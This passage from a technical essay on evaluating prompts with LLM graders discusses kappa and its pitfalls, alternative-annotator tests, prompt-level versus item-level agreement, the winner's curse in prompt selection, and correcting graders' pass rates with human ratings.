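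All these figures have sampling error. The standard error of kappa is approximately $\sqrt{p_o(1-p_o)/n}\,/\,(1-p_e)$. With $n = 100$ rated answers and the shares in the table, that is 0.07, so the true kappa could plausibly be anywhere from 0.60 to 0.88. If two graders compared on 100 answers have kappas of 0.74 and 0.68, the difference is very little evidence about which is better.

### Kappa and the share of good outputs

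Kappa also depends on the share of outputs that are good, so improving a prompt can lower kappa even when the grader recognises right and wrong answers as well as before. Suppose the statute team improves its prompt until 95% of the answers are correct, and the grader keeps its sensitivity of 85% and specificity of 97%. Agreement only falls from 88% to 86%, but chance agreement rises to 78%, so kappa drops from 0.74 to 0.35.

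Zhang and Coston used Claude Opus 4.8 to grade whether a response acknowledged that past decisions had influenced the data. For instance, children whom a welfare office decided to help may have done better because of that help. In a sample of responses from older Claude models, the grader agreed with the human rater on 82 of 90, with a kappa of 0.81. In a sample from newer models, it agreed at nearly the same rate, on 95 of 105, but kappa was only 0.53. The newer models acknowledged the problem most of the time, which left few responses that didn't and so raised the agreement expected by chance, which kappa corrects for.

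A more extreme case comes from the same 105 responses. The grader also assessed whether each explanation accurately described its code, and it matched the rater on 102. Kappa was still exactly zero, because the grader marked every explanation accurate, including the three that the rater marked inaccurate, and it could have done that without reading any of them.

A kappa of zero on a sample with only three bad outputs is weak evidence that the grader can't find faults, because such a sample is unsuited to testing this. Zhang and Coston drew up a second sample of 45 responses, picked for unusual methods and difficult cases. The grader agreed with the human ratings on 43 of them, with a kappa of 0.65. A team that wants to know whether its grader catches bad outputs needs human ratings of enough bad outputs, even if it has to seek them out. Seeking them out changes the mix of good and bad outputs,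 so the sample's percent agreement and kappa don't carry over to ordinary use. Sensitivity and specificity carry over better, provided the outputs in the sample are about as hard to grade as ordinary ones.

### Close averages with weak agreement

A team that only looks at averages can miss poor agreement altogether. GPT-5.4 graded the exam chatbot's answers from 0 to 2 on two criteria: whether the university's documents supported them, and whether they were correct. Farinas and colleagues compared its scores with those of three human raters:

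| | Average, humans | Average, grader | Weighted kappa, grader and humans | Weighted kappa, pairs of humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported by the documents | 1.632 | 1.667 | 0.400 | 0.87 |
| Correct | 1.240 | 1.442 | 0.144 | 0.60 |

On support, the grader's and raters' average scores differ by only 0.035, but the grader agreed with the raters far less than the raters agreed with each other. The averages are close because the grader's scores are too high on some answers and too low on others, and these errors cancel. On correctness, the grader matched the raters' median score on only 18 of the 43 answers.

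These numbers are small, and they changed a lot when the answers changed. The researchers repeated the comparison on answers from another version of the same chatbot, which ran the underlying model at full numerical precision. With the same grader and rubric, kappa for correctness rose from 0.144 to 0.463, and the grader now matched the raters on 30 of 43 answers. The two versions also ran on different servers and different code, so precision may not be the cause. A kappa therefore describes a grader on a particular set of outputs. If a team measures it in the first week and then rewrites the prompt, it may no longer hold.

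### A comparison of 21 graders

Norman and colleagues made the widest set of measurements, collecting about 541,000 judgments from 21 models by nine developers in March and April 2026. They measured agreement with the labels, repeatability, and position bias on JudgeBench, 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, and 2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer from RewardBench. They turned off or shortened reasoning in models that normally reason before answering, so those models may do better in ordinary use.

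Repeatability here is Krippendorff's alpha between three to five repeats of the same judgment. To measure position bias, the researchers showed every pair in both orders and took the distance between 0.5 and the share of wins for the answer in first place. These are seven of the 21 graders, with their rank on each benchmark in brackets and the last two columns from MT-Bench:

| Grader | Kappa, MT-Bench | Kappa, JudgeBench | Kappa, RewardBench | Repeatability | Position bias |
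|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 (1) | 0.841 (2) | 0.898 (1) | 0.977 | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 (2) | 0.875 (1) | 0.879 (4) | 0.958 | 0.004 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 (5) | 0.283 (20) | 0.769 (17) | 0.954 | 0.057 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.457 (7) | 0.606 (9) | 0.879 (5) | 0.932 | 0.083 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.437 (14) | 0.578 (12) | 0.817 (13) | 0.988 | 0.125 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.430 (17) | 0.715 (5) | 0.834 (10) | 0.888 | 0.020 |
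| Qwen 3 8B | 0.406 (18) | 0.289 (19) | 0.616 (21) | 0.992 | 0.192 |

Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, was the most repeatable grader in the study and had the worst position bias, with one of the two positions winning about 69% of its comparisons. Repeating a comparison in the same order can't reveal position bias, as the experiment by Shaik and colleagues showed, so the two results are compatible, although the paper calls them a paradox.

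Eleven of the 21 graders moved by at least four places between MT-Bench and JudgeBench, and Llama 3.3 70B fell from fifth to twentieth. Many of the smaller moves are probably noise, because the MT-Bench kappas range only from 0.376 to 0.511 and neighbours in the ranking differ by less than 0.01 on average. Llama's fall is not noise, because its kappa of 0.283 on JudgeBench is less than half that of the fifth-placed model there. A team that chose its grader on MT-Bench, where the labels are preferences, could end up with one that is poor at spotting wrong answers.

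The paper's lead finding is "kappa deflation". On MT-Bench, percent agreement was 34 to 41 points higher than kappa for every grader, and Norman and colleagues conclude that raw agreement greatly overstates how well graders discriminate. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures are 84.9% and 0.511, which are inconsistent if both describe the same comparisons. With two labels, each used half the time, chance agreement is 0.5, and 84.9% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.70. Norman and colleagues put chance agreement at about one third, for three equally common labels, but that would raise kappa to 0.77 and make the mismatch worse.

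The likely explanation is how the two measures treat ties. By the paper's definitions, percent agreement leaves out comparisons the human called a tie, while kappa uses all the human labels ("A", "B" and "tie"). Graders rarely declare a tie. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), for instance, GPT-4.1 did so in only 4.25% of comparisons from single-turn conversations. Such a grader gets nearly all the human ties wrong, which lowers its kappa but doesn't affect its percent agreement.

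A rough calculation shows that ties are enough to account for the gap. Suppose people call a fifth of the comparisons a tie and divide the rest evenly between A and B. The grader never calls a tie, and it agrees with people on 84.9% of the rest. Its agreement over all comparisons is then $0.8 \times 0.849 = 0.68$, chance agreement is 0.40, and kappa is 0.47, within the range that the study reports. On RewardBench, which has no ties, the kappa formula for two equally common labels converts Gemini's 95.6% agreement to 0.91, close to the reported 0.90.

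About 15 points of Gemini's 34-point gap on MT-Bench come from correcting for chance, and the other 19 probably come from the ties. The paper's advice to report kappa is still good, but a kappa near 0.5 on this benchmark is not as poor as it sounds, because people do no better. In the 2023 study, with ties counted, two people agreed with each other 63% of the time and GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time. If chance agreement is one third, those rates give kappas of about 0.45 and 0.49.

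Leaving ties out also has a drawback, because it hides how often a grader fails to pick a winner. Zheng and colleagues compared graders with human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two chatbots. GPT-4 and other graders agreed with people about equally often once ties were excluded, but GPT-4 gave a clear verdict on far more of the pairs. A grader that calls every difficult pair a tie can still have high agreement, but it is of little use for choosing between two similar prompts.

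### Comparing a grader with individual raters

A team can't tell from a kappa of 0.74 whether the grader is good enough to replace a person. Two recent methods are meant to test this directly by checking whether the grader's ratings would stand out among those of the human raters.

The one in *Judge's Verdict* has two stages. Han and colleagues first required a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, and 36 of 54 models reached it. They then put each model in a group with the three human raters, computed kappa for every pair, and expressed the model's average kappa with the humans as a z-score:

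$$z = \frac{\kappa_{\text{grader}} - \mu_{\text{human}}}{\sigma_{\text{human}}},$$

where $\mu_{\text{human}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{human}}$ are the average and the standard deviation of the humans' kappas. Pairs of humans averaged 0.801. A model passed as "human-like" if $z$ was between −1 and 1, which 23 models achieved. Another four were above 1, meaning that they agreed with the raters unusually well.

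Han and colleagues leave open whether those four are more reliable than a person or miss distinctions that people draw for good reasons. The earlier example of the grader that is always right suggests that a high $z$ is not suspicious in itself. When there is a reference answer to compare with, as here, greater reliability seems at least as likely an explanation.

The second stage is meant to catch graders that follow the human ratings but are consistently too harsh or too lenient, which a correlation can't detect. The reasoning is sound, but the second stage added very little in these results. The nine models it removed had the lowest correlations among the 36, and raising the correlation threshold from 0.80 to 0.825 would have selected the same 27 models.

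The threshold on $z$ is also rather fragile, because the standard deviation comes from only three human raters. One standard deviation is roughly 0.02 to 0.03 of kappa, and one model passed with a kappa of 0.753 while another failed with 0.754. Surprisingly, Llama 3 70B, an open model from 2024, ranked near the top, while the chat version of GPT-5 failed. Perhaps newer models use a different standard for half marks, which would lower their agreement with raters who have learned a particular convention.

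### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, compare the grader with one rater at a time. The test needs at least three raters and between 50 and 100 outputs, and goes like this:

1. Leave out one rater. For each output, compute how well the grader's mark agrees with the marks of the remaining raters, and how well the left-out rater's mark agrees with them. For categories, this is the share of the remaining raters who gave the same mark; for numbers, it is based on the squared distance.
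2. Count how often the grader does at least as well as the left-out rater, and how often the rater does at least as well as the grader. Call these shares $\rho^f$ and $\rho^h$. An output on which they do equally well counts towards both.
3. Test whether $\rho^f > \rho^h - \varepsilon$, using a paired t-test. The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects the fact that a grader is cheaper than a person, so it may be slightly worse and still be the better choice.
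4. Repeat this for every rater, and tighten the significance threshold to make up for running several tests.
5. Compute the *winning rate*, the share of raters for whom the grader passes. If it is at least 0.5, the grader can replace a human rater.

Suppose three lawyers have marked 100 of the statute answers. With the first lawyer left out, she and the grader do equally well on 72 answers, the grader does better on 16, and she does better on 12. Then $\rho^f = 0.88$ and $\rho^h = 0.84$. With an allowance of 0.1, the t-statistic is −2.6 and the p-value is about 0.005, which is low enough even after correcting for three tests. If the grader does as well against one of the other two lawyers, its winning rate is at least two thirds and it passes.

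The allowance strongly affects the outcome. With $\varepsilon = 0$, the same counts give a p-value of about 0.23, so the grader fails even though it did slightly better than the lawyer. 100 outputs are too few for the test to establish such a small lead. With an allowance of 0.2, a grader would pass even if the counts were reversed, with 12 wins to the lawyer's 16. A team should set the allowance before looking at the results and report it alongside them.

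Calderon and colleagues tried six models and four ways of prompting them on ten datasets. On nine of the ten, at least one combination passed. This is encouraging, but a dataset counted as a success if any of up to 24 combinations passed, so a team's first attempt may still fail.

Researchers have started to use the test before handing their grading to an LLM. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) wanted GPT-4o to score French middle-school students' science answers as incorrect, partly correct or correct. Human raters first scored a random tenth of the answers. GPT-4o's winning rate was 1.00, meaning it passed against every rater. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.740 among the humans and 0.752 with GPT-4o added. The researchers then let GPT-4o score the rest.

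The original test requires the same people to rate all the outputs, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. A program draws a random sample of the outputs, with repeats allowed, and picks three human ratings for each. It computes Krippendorff's alpha for these ratings, replaces one rating per output with the grader's, and computes alpha again. It repeats this process many times. The grader passes if, in at least 95% of the rounds, the replacement lowers alpha by less than a set margin.

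The standard margin with three ratings per output is a tenth of the human disagreement. If the human alpha is 0.70, disagreement is 0.30 and the margin is 0.03, so the alpha with the grader must stay above 0.67. The margin grows as human agreement falls. Omar and colleagues advise against running the test when human agreement is below 0.2, because there is then hardly any shared judgment for a grader to match.

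The researchers applied the test to 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt that asks for reasoning first, graders passed in 71 of 201 cases. With the best of five prompting methods for each grader, they passed in 95, or 47%. Part of that increase may be luck, because the researchers chose the best method using the same ratings they used for the test. A team that rewrites its rubric until the grader passes has the same problem, and needs a fresh batch of human ratings to confirm the result.

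Whether a grader passed depended mostly on the task, and about 100 outputs were often enough to find out. At an invented rate of three minutes per answer, three raters would need 15 hours in total to rate 100 answers each. That is only five hours more than one lawyer would need to rate a single version of the prompt on all 200 questions.

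## Why agreement on single outputs does not settle which prompt is better

A team that has rated its hundred answers knows the grader's *item-level agreement*, which is how often it agrees with people about a single answer. When improving a prompt, the statute team can tolerate a wrong mark on question 37, but it has to know whether the new prompt's answers are better on average than the old prompt's. If the grader and human raters agree about that comparison, they have *prompt-level agreement*. A grader with good item-level agreement can still lack it.

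### How grading errors enter a comparison

Let $E(p) = S_g(p) - S_h(p)$ be the grader's average error on the answers from prompt $p$, that is, its average score minus the average human score. Then

$$S_g(p') - S_g(p) = \big[S_h(p') - S_h(p)\big] + \big[E(p') - E(p)\big].$$

The measured difference between two prompts is the true difference plus the change in the grader's error from one prompt to the other, so only error that is the same for both prompts cancels. A kappa measured on one batch of answers gives no information about how the error changes between prompts.

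With pass/fail grades the effect is easy to work out. Let $\pi(p)$ be the share of answers that are truly acceptable, $s$ the grader's sensitivity and $t$ its specificity. The grader passes a share $s$ of the good answers and a share $1-t$ of the bad ones, so

$$S_g(p) = s\,\pi(p) + (1-t)\big(1-\pi(p)\big) = (1-t) + (s+t-1)\,\pi(p).$$

If $s$ and $t$ are the same for both prompts, the term $1-t$ cancels:

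$$S_g(p') - S_g(p) = (s+t-1)\,\big[\pi(p') - \pi(p)\big].$$

Such a grader shrinks every difference by the same factor but never reverses one, as long as $s+t$ is greater than 1. For the fire-safety grader, whose ratings gave $s = 0.85$ and $t = 0.968$, the factor is 0.818, and a true gain of 4 points appears as 3.3. The number of questions needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of its size, and $1/0.818^2 \approx 1.5$, so the team needs about half as many questions again. (The real cost is slightly higher, because a pass rate nearer to 50% is also noisier.)

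Now let the sensitivity change. The fire-safety grader tended to fail correct answers that gave more detail than the agency's own. Suppose prompt A produces full answers, of which 72% are truly right, and prompt B imitates the agency's brief style and is right 70% of the time. The grader's sensitivity is 0.85 on A's answers but 0.95 on B's, because fewer of B's correct answers contain extra detail. Its specificity is 0.968 on both. The grader's pass rates are then

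$$\text{A: } 0.032 + 0.818 \times 0.72 \approx 0.621, \qquad \text{B: } 0.032 + 0.918 \times 0.70 \approx 0.675.$$

The team would replace the better prompt with the worse one and record a gain of more than 5 points. They would see no sign of the error in item-level agreement, which is 88% on A's answers and 96% on B's. The comparison is wrong because the grader marks B's answers more accurately than A's. Testing on more questions would only make the team more confident in the wrong choice.

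Much smaller shifts can hide a real improvement. If the share of good answers rises from 70% to 74% but the grader's sensitivity falls from 0.85 to 0.81 on the new prompt's answers, the grader's scores will not show the improvement. With 100 rated answers per prompt, of which about 70 are good, each estimate of sensitivity has a standard error of about 4 points, so an ordinary check against human ratings could easily miss a fall of that size.

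*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) shows how strongly an instruction about style can move a grader. In its benchmark, Arena-Hard-Auto, GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's answers to 500 difficult user questions with those of a fixed baseline model. Llama-3.1-70B scored 44.5 with no special instruction and 53.5 when asked for more detail. The researchers then estimated how much length and formatting swayed the verdicts, and adjusted the scores for this. After the adjustment, the detailed version scored 39.8, about 2 points below the plain version's 41.7.

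The experiment doesn't settle which of those results is right, because Li and colleagues report no human ratings of these versions. The adjustment removes any reward for length, whether or not it was deserved, and it may overcorrect. A version that used more formatting had scored about the same as the plain one (44.9), but after the adjustment it was almost 7 points behind.

A team can test for a shifting error if people and the grader both score some answers from each prompt. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, recommend a regression for this purpose. They use it for comparing models, but it works equally well with prompts:

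$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{grader} + \beta_2\,\text{prompt} + \beta_3\,(\text{grader} \times \text{prompt}).$$

Here $\beta_1$ measures whether the grader is stricter or more lenient than people overall, which does not bias a comparison between prompts. The last coefficient, $\beta_3$, measures whether its strictness depends on the prompt. For scores from 1 to 10, Dubois and colleagues fit the equation to an underlying continuous scale. Their worked examples use simulated data, so they illustrate the method but don't show how often real graders' strictness depends on the prompt. The test also requires many ratings, because estimating the change in error between two prompts takes about four times as many as estimating the overall error to the same precision.

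### Scales with more than two levels

Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) proved in *LLMs Judging LLMs* that a better-than-random pass/fail grader ranks candidates correctly, given enough questions, if its error rates are the same for every candidate. With three or more grade levels, the grader's scores alone may not determine the true ranking, even if its error rates are the same for every candidate.

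Suppose the true marks are 0 (wrong), 1 (partly right) and 2 (fully right). The grader always marks wrong and fully right answers correctly, but it gives half the partly right answers a 0 and the other half a 1, so their average is 0.5. Prompt A makes every answer partly right, for a true average of 1. Prompt B makes 40% of the answers fully right and 60% wrong, for a true average of 0.8. The grader's averages are 0.5 for A and 0.8 for B. The grader applies the same rules to both prompts, but it ranks the worse prompt higher because those rules undervalue partly right answers, which are all that A produces.

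This favors pass/fail grading for comparing prompts, but not decisively. Pass/fail grading misses improvements that don't cross the threshold, and a good grader may distort a longer scale only slightly. Vossler and colleagues also tested how rankings on five real benchmarks changed when error rates could vary between candidates. The rankings hardly changed on three benchmarks, but the correlation with the original ranking fell to 0.77 on MMLU-Pro and 0.86 on Omni-MATH. The Omni-MATH candidates were close together, as successive versions of a prompt usually are.

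### How many questions a comparison needs

Even with a perfect grader, the new prompt may win only because the test happened to include questions that suit it. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the test questions as a random sample of all the questions users might ask, and derives standard errors from that assumption. Its most useful advice for prompt iteration is to compare the prompts question by question. Some questions are harder than others for both prompts, and subtracting one prompt's score from the other's on each question removes this shared variation.

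With pass/fail grades, only the questions on which the two prompts get different marks matter. If the new prompt gains a share $b$ of the questions and loses a share $c$, the difference is $b - c$ and its standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

In the round described at the start, passes rose from 116 to 124 out of 200. Suppose that 20 answers went from fail to pass and 12 went the other way. The gain is 4 points with a standard error of 2.8, so the 95% interval runs from −1.5 to 9.5 points. A change with no effect would produce a split at least as uneven as 20 to 12 about one time in five. If the team had ignored the pairing, it would have computed a standard error of 4.9 points.

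To have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of $\delta$ at the usual 5% level, a team needs about $n = 7.84\,v/\delta^2$ questions, where $v$ is the variance of the difference on a single question. The table assumes pass rates near 60%:

| Gain in the grader's score | 10% of questions change mark | 20% change mark | Separate questions for each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1,950 | 3,900 | 9,400 each |
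| 4 points | 480 | 970 | 2,350 each |
| 10 points | 70 | 150 | 380 each |

These gains are measured by the grader and can be smaller than the true gains. If 20% of the questions get a different mark under the new prompt and the grader measures a true 4-point gain as 3.3 points, the team needs about 1,450 questions to detect the gain instead of 970.

The variance $v$ depends on how much the new prompt changes the answers. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured values of $v$ between roughly 0.03 and 0.2 when language models rewrote their own instructions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that $v$ is typically close to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the pass rate. This is 0.24 at a pass rate of 60%, so two versions of a prompt are usually easier to compare than two models.

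Part of the noise comes from the assistant, which may answer the same question well on one attempt and badly on the next. Averaging over several answers to each question reduces this noise, whereas scoring one answer several times only averages out the grader's own randomness. Wang calculates that on a test of 164 programming problems, a typical pair of models must differ by about 11 points for a significant result if the analysis ignores that both answered the same questions. Comparing the models question by question lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over several answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. Miller warns against lowering the assistant's temperature to reduce the noise, since this changes the behaviour under test and can increase the variation between questions.

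The formulas also assume that the questions are independent. If forty of the statute team's questions concern the same decree, they behave more like a few questions than like forty. On one reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one. Published comparisons often fall short of these standards. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such tests, re-analyses a public comparison of several models. A third of the gaps between adjacent models on the leaderboard were not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

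### The inflated score of the best prompt

Picking the highest-scoring of many prompts creates another error, even if the grader is perfect. Suppose a team tests 20 prompts on 100 questions each, and all 20 are equally good, with 60% acceptable answers. Each score has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4/100}$, or 4.9 points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning prompt looks about $1.87 \times 4.9 \approx 9$ points better than it is. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that it affects anyone who picks the best of several prompts and reports the score used to choose it, even if no model is trained.

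The figure of 9 points is based on independent errors, as if each prompt had its own 100 questions. Usually all 20 prompts answer the same questions, so an easy batch raises all the scores together and doesn't help any one prompt win. Hu and Tang separate this shared error from the error specific to each prompt, and only the specific error inflates the winner's score on average. The variance of the specific error is half the variance of the difference between two prompts' marks on one question, divided by $n$. If any two prompts get different marks on 16% of the questions, the specific error has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.08/100}$, or 2.8 points, and the winner's score is about 5 points too high on average.

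When the prompts differ in quality, some of the winner's lead is real. If the candidates' true quality has standard deviation $\tau$ and the specific error is $e$, about $\tau^2/(\tau^2 + e^2)$ of the winner's lead over the average candidate is real. Hu and Tang found that with 16 test items, this share ranged from 1% to 51%, depending on the model and task.

Step-by-step iteration has a similar problem, because the loop keeps only the changes that scored well. If a change lowers the true score by 3 points and the test's standard error is also 3 points, the loop accepts the change about one time in six. When accepted, it appears to raise the score by 1.6 points on average. Harmful proposals are common. In Hu and Tang's main experiments, the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4 to 39% of later rewrites improved on the version they were meant to replace.

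Hu and Tang measured the combined effect in a preregistered experiment. Alibaba's small, open Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for classifying questions, sorting bank customers' queries and solving school maths problems. Fixed code scored the answers, so grader errors did not affect the results. After 20 rounds, the final prompt scored 13 to 20 points higher on the 16 items used for selection than on 600 held-out items. With 256 selection items, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

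They also ran GEPA, the optimiser described earlier, with 16 validation examples. The reported gain on question classification was 38.8 points, but the real gain was 19.2. On the bank queries, the reported gain was 18.8 points and the real gain was 1.2. On the maths problems, the reported gain was 6.2 points, but the new prompt was 0.9 points worse. With 256 examples, the reported and real gains differed by at most 3 points.

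Using more examples to select prompts made the reported score more accurate but didn't always lead to a better prompt. GEPA's real gains were about the same with 16 examples as with 256, probably because the smaller set let it try far more candidates on the same budget. In the simpler loops, the larger set raised the real gain by 6 to 11 points on question classification but did not detectably raise it on maths.

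Requiring statistical significance before accepting a change made results worse on question classification. With 16 items, almost no change passes such a test, and the loops that used one ended 7 to 12 points behind those that kept any change with a higher score. A team may reasonably keep a change on weak evidence, as long as it doesn't then trust the score that led it to keep the change.

The easiest remedy is to score the starting prompt and the final prompt on fresh inputs. In Hu and Tang's loops, scoring 64 fresh inputs removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still about as large as many real gains, so confirming a small improvement takes a few hundred inputs.

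Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, use fresh inputs more thoroughly. After the search ends, they freeze a shortlist of prompts and repeatedly split a new pool of questions in two. They use one part to set each prompt's weight and the other to measure how well the weighted choice performs, then average the results over all the splits. This average estimates the selection procedure's expected performance rather than the performance of a single prompt that won by luck.

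### Graders as rankers of whole systems

Few studies directly test whether graders and people prefer the same prompts, but researchers have studied whether graders rank whole AI models as people do. In 2024, Li and colleagues argued that the usual measure, a rank correlation with human preferences, can fail to show that a benchmark can't tell similar models apart. They proposed three other measures, two of which bear directly on choosing between prompts. *Separability* is the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. *Agreement with confidence* scores a pair 1 if the benchmark and the human ranking both separate the two models and agree on their order, −1 if both separate them but disagree on their order, and 0 if either can't separate them.

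Across 20 models, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard-Auto had similar rank correlations with the human ranking from Chatbot Arena votes, 0.90 and 0.93. But MT-Bench separated only 23% of the model pairs, compared with 87% for Arena-Hard-Auto, and its agreement was 27%, compared with 91%. (By the stated definition, agreement can't exceed separability, so Li and colleagues presumably averaged only over pairs that the human votes separated.) Separability is more relevant to a team choosing between two similar prompts, because a grader can rank twenty models roughly correctly and still be unable to distinguish those close in quality.

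In *JuStRank*, Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) made the first large comparison of how well graders rank systems. They had 48 graders score the answers of 63 systems to 500 instructions. Ten language models, each prompted in four ways, made up 40 of the graders, and the other eight were *reward models*, models trained to output only a score. They compared each grader's ranking with the Chatbot Arena ranking using Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The best grader reached 0.83, which means that it ordered about 91 pairs in 100 the same way as Chatbot Arena.

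In another benchmark, the graders that did best on single answers were not always the best at ranking systems. Gera and colleagues explain this by how errors are distributed between systems, which is the change in $E$ from the derivation above. For example, most graders overrated the model Athene-70B so strongly that they often ranked it first. Graders tended to rank systems worse when their bias varied more from system to system ($r = -0.56$), and better when they exaggerated the gap between strong and weak systems ($r = 0.55$).

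Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, give another reason why item-level and system-level results can diverge. A wrong verdict harms a ranking much more when human raters find the two texts far apart than when they find them nearly equal, but ordinary agreement counts both errors the same. Brocai and Becker simulated graders that all agreed with people on exactly 60% of pairs. The graders whose errors fell on pairs that people found far apart produced much worse rankings.

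The same pattern appeared with real graders. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, gave the same verdict on only 22% of pairs of school texts when the order was swapped, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano. Yet its readability ranking of 200 texts correlated with the teachers' ranking almost as well, at 0.68 against 0.69 for GPT-5.4-nano. This is less reassuring for a team comparing two versions of a prompt, which has only one pair to judge, usually a close one. The school texts ranged widely in difficulty, so the ranking could draw on many pairs that were far apart.

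A newer study tests whether good rankings really can come from poor item-level agreement. In a preregistered experiment, Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five current models grade 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons between nine systems. On 23 pairs of systems, the human votes showed a clear winner:

| Grader | Kappa with single votes | Kendall's $\tau$ | Significant results that matched the human winner | Pairs not settled with up to 100 verdicts |
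|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 22 of 23 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 22 of 23 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 17 of 19 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 15 of 17 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 7 of 14 | 16 |

Han and Kim had predicted a median $\tau$ above 0.8, but it was 0.67. Still, the two best graders support the optimistic view, because their rankings nearly matched the voters' despite their low kappas. The kappas were low partly because each reference was a single visitor's vote, and visitors often disagree. Averaging over many votes removes that noise.

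Item-level agreement was also more informative here than the absolute kappa values suggest, because no grader with a higher kappa ranked the systems worse than one with a lower kappa. Five graders provide only weak evidence, but the result suggests using kappa to choose between graders tested on the same data rather than as a threshold for trusting one.

Half of GPT-6 Luna's statistically significant results were wrong, and collecting more verdicts didn't help because its errors favoured particular systems. It ran with reasoning turned off, which may be part of the cause. Asking a second grader wasn't a reliable check either, since Haiku and Flash-Lite each had one wrong result, and it was the same one. The votes also record what visitors liked, which may not be what was correct. Han and Kim suggest that the larger Claude models may have matched the votes less well because they give more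 weight to correctness, but they can't test this with their data.

On more subjective work, graders can fail even at ranking. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which covers marketing ideas, found that the rank correlation between graders and human panels was typically 0.35 or lower, and that changing the grader often changed the order of the models.

### When a poor grader can still rank prompts

A grader with poor item-level agreement can still rank two prompts correctly if its error rates are the same for both and the true difference is large. A grader with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.65 for every prompt would agree with people on 65% of answers, far less often than the fire-safety grader. It would pass 56.6% of prompt A's answers and 56.0% of prompt B's in the earlier example, which is the right order. The fire-safety grader ranked them in the wrong order despite being much more accurate.

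Detecting that difference of 0.6 points would take tens of thousands of questions, which is impractical for any team. A true gap of 20 points would shrink to 6, which a paired test on about a thousand questions could detect. So a crude grader that doesn't favor either prompt may be good enough for the first rewrite of a careless prompt. In one of Hu and Tang's experiments, with a more recent Qwen model, the first round produced roughly all of the final gain. After that, most proposals made the prompt worse and the real improvements were small, so a slight change in the grader's strictness could decide which version won.

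## Correcting grader scores with a small set of human ratings

The fire-safety grader passed 62% of the answers, while the human raters accepted 72%. A team can correct for such a gap by measuring it, which takes fewer human ratings than scoring every version of the prompt by hand. In practice, the correction methods differ mainly in whether they let a team reuse ratings of an earlier prompt's answers.

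### Correcting a pass rate

The oldest method comes from epidemiology. In 1978 two researchers showed how to estimate the share of people with a disease from an imperfect screening test, and a pass/fail grader is a test of the same kind. The correction turns round the earlier formula for the pass rate $S_g$ of a grader with sensitivity $s$ and specificity $t$, and gives the true share of good outputs, $\pi$:

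$$\pi = \frac{S_g + t - 1}{s + t - 1}.$$

Suppose the statute team writes a new prompt and the grader passes 68% of its answers. With the fire-safety grader's $s = 0.85$ and $t = 0.968$, the corrected rate is $0.648 / 0.818$, or about 79%, which is 11 points higher than the raw score.

The corrected rate is less certain than it looks, since $s$ and $t$ are estimates too. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a variance that includes both sources of error. With $n$ graded outputs, and human ratings of $m_1$ good and $m_0$ bad ones, it is approximately

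$$\frac{\dfrac{S_g(1-S_g)}{n} + \pi^2\,\dfrac{s(1-s)}{m_1} + (1-\pi)^2\,\dfrac{t(1-t)}{m_0}}{(s+t-1)^2}.$$

If the team has graded 200 answers, and measured $s$ and $t$ on 72 good and 28 bad answers, the standard error is 5.8 points and the 95% interval is 68% to 91%. Grading an unlimited number of answers would reduce the standard error only to 4.2 points. If a lawyer instead rated 100 of the new prompt's answers directly, the standard error would be 4.1 points without a grader. The correction is therefore useful mainly when the team already has ratings from an earlier prompt.

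Lee and colleagues worked out when correcting a grader's scores with human ratings works better than using the same number of human ratings directly. If the grader's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 0.854 even in the most favourable case, where half the outputs are good. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

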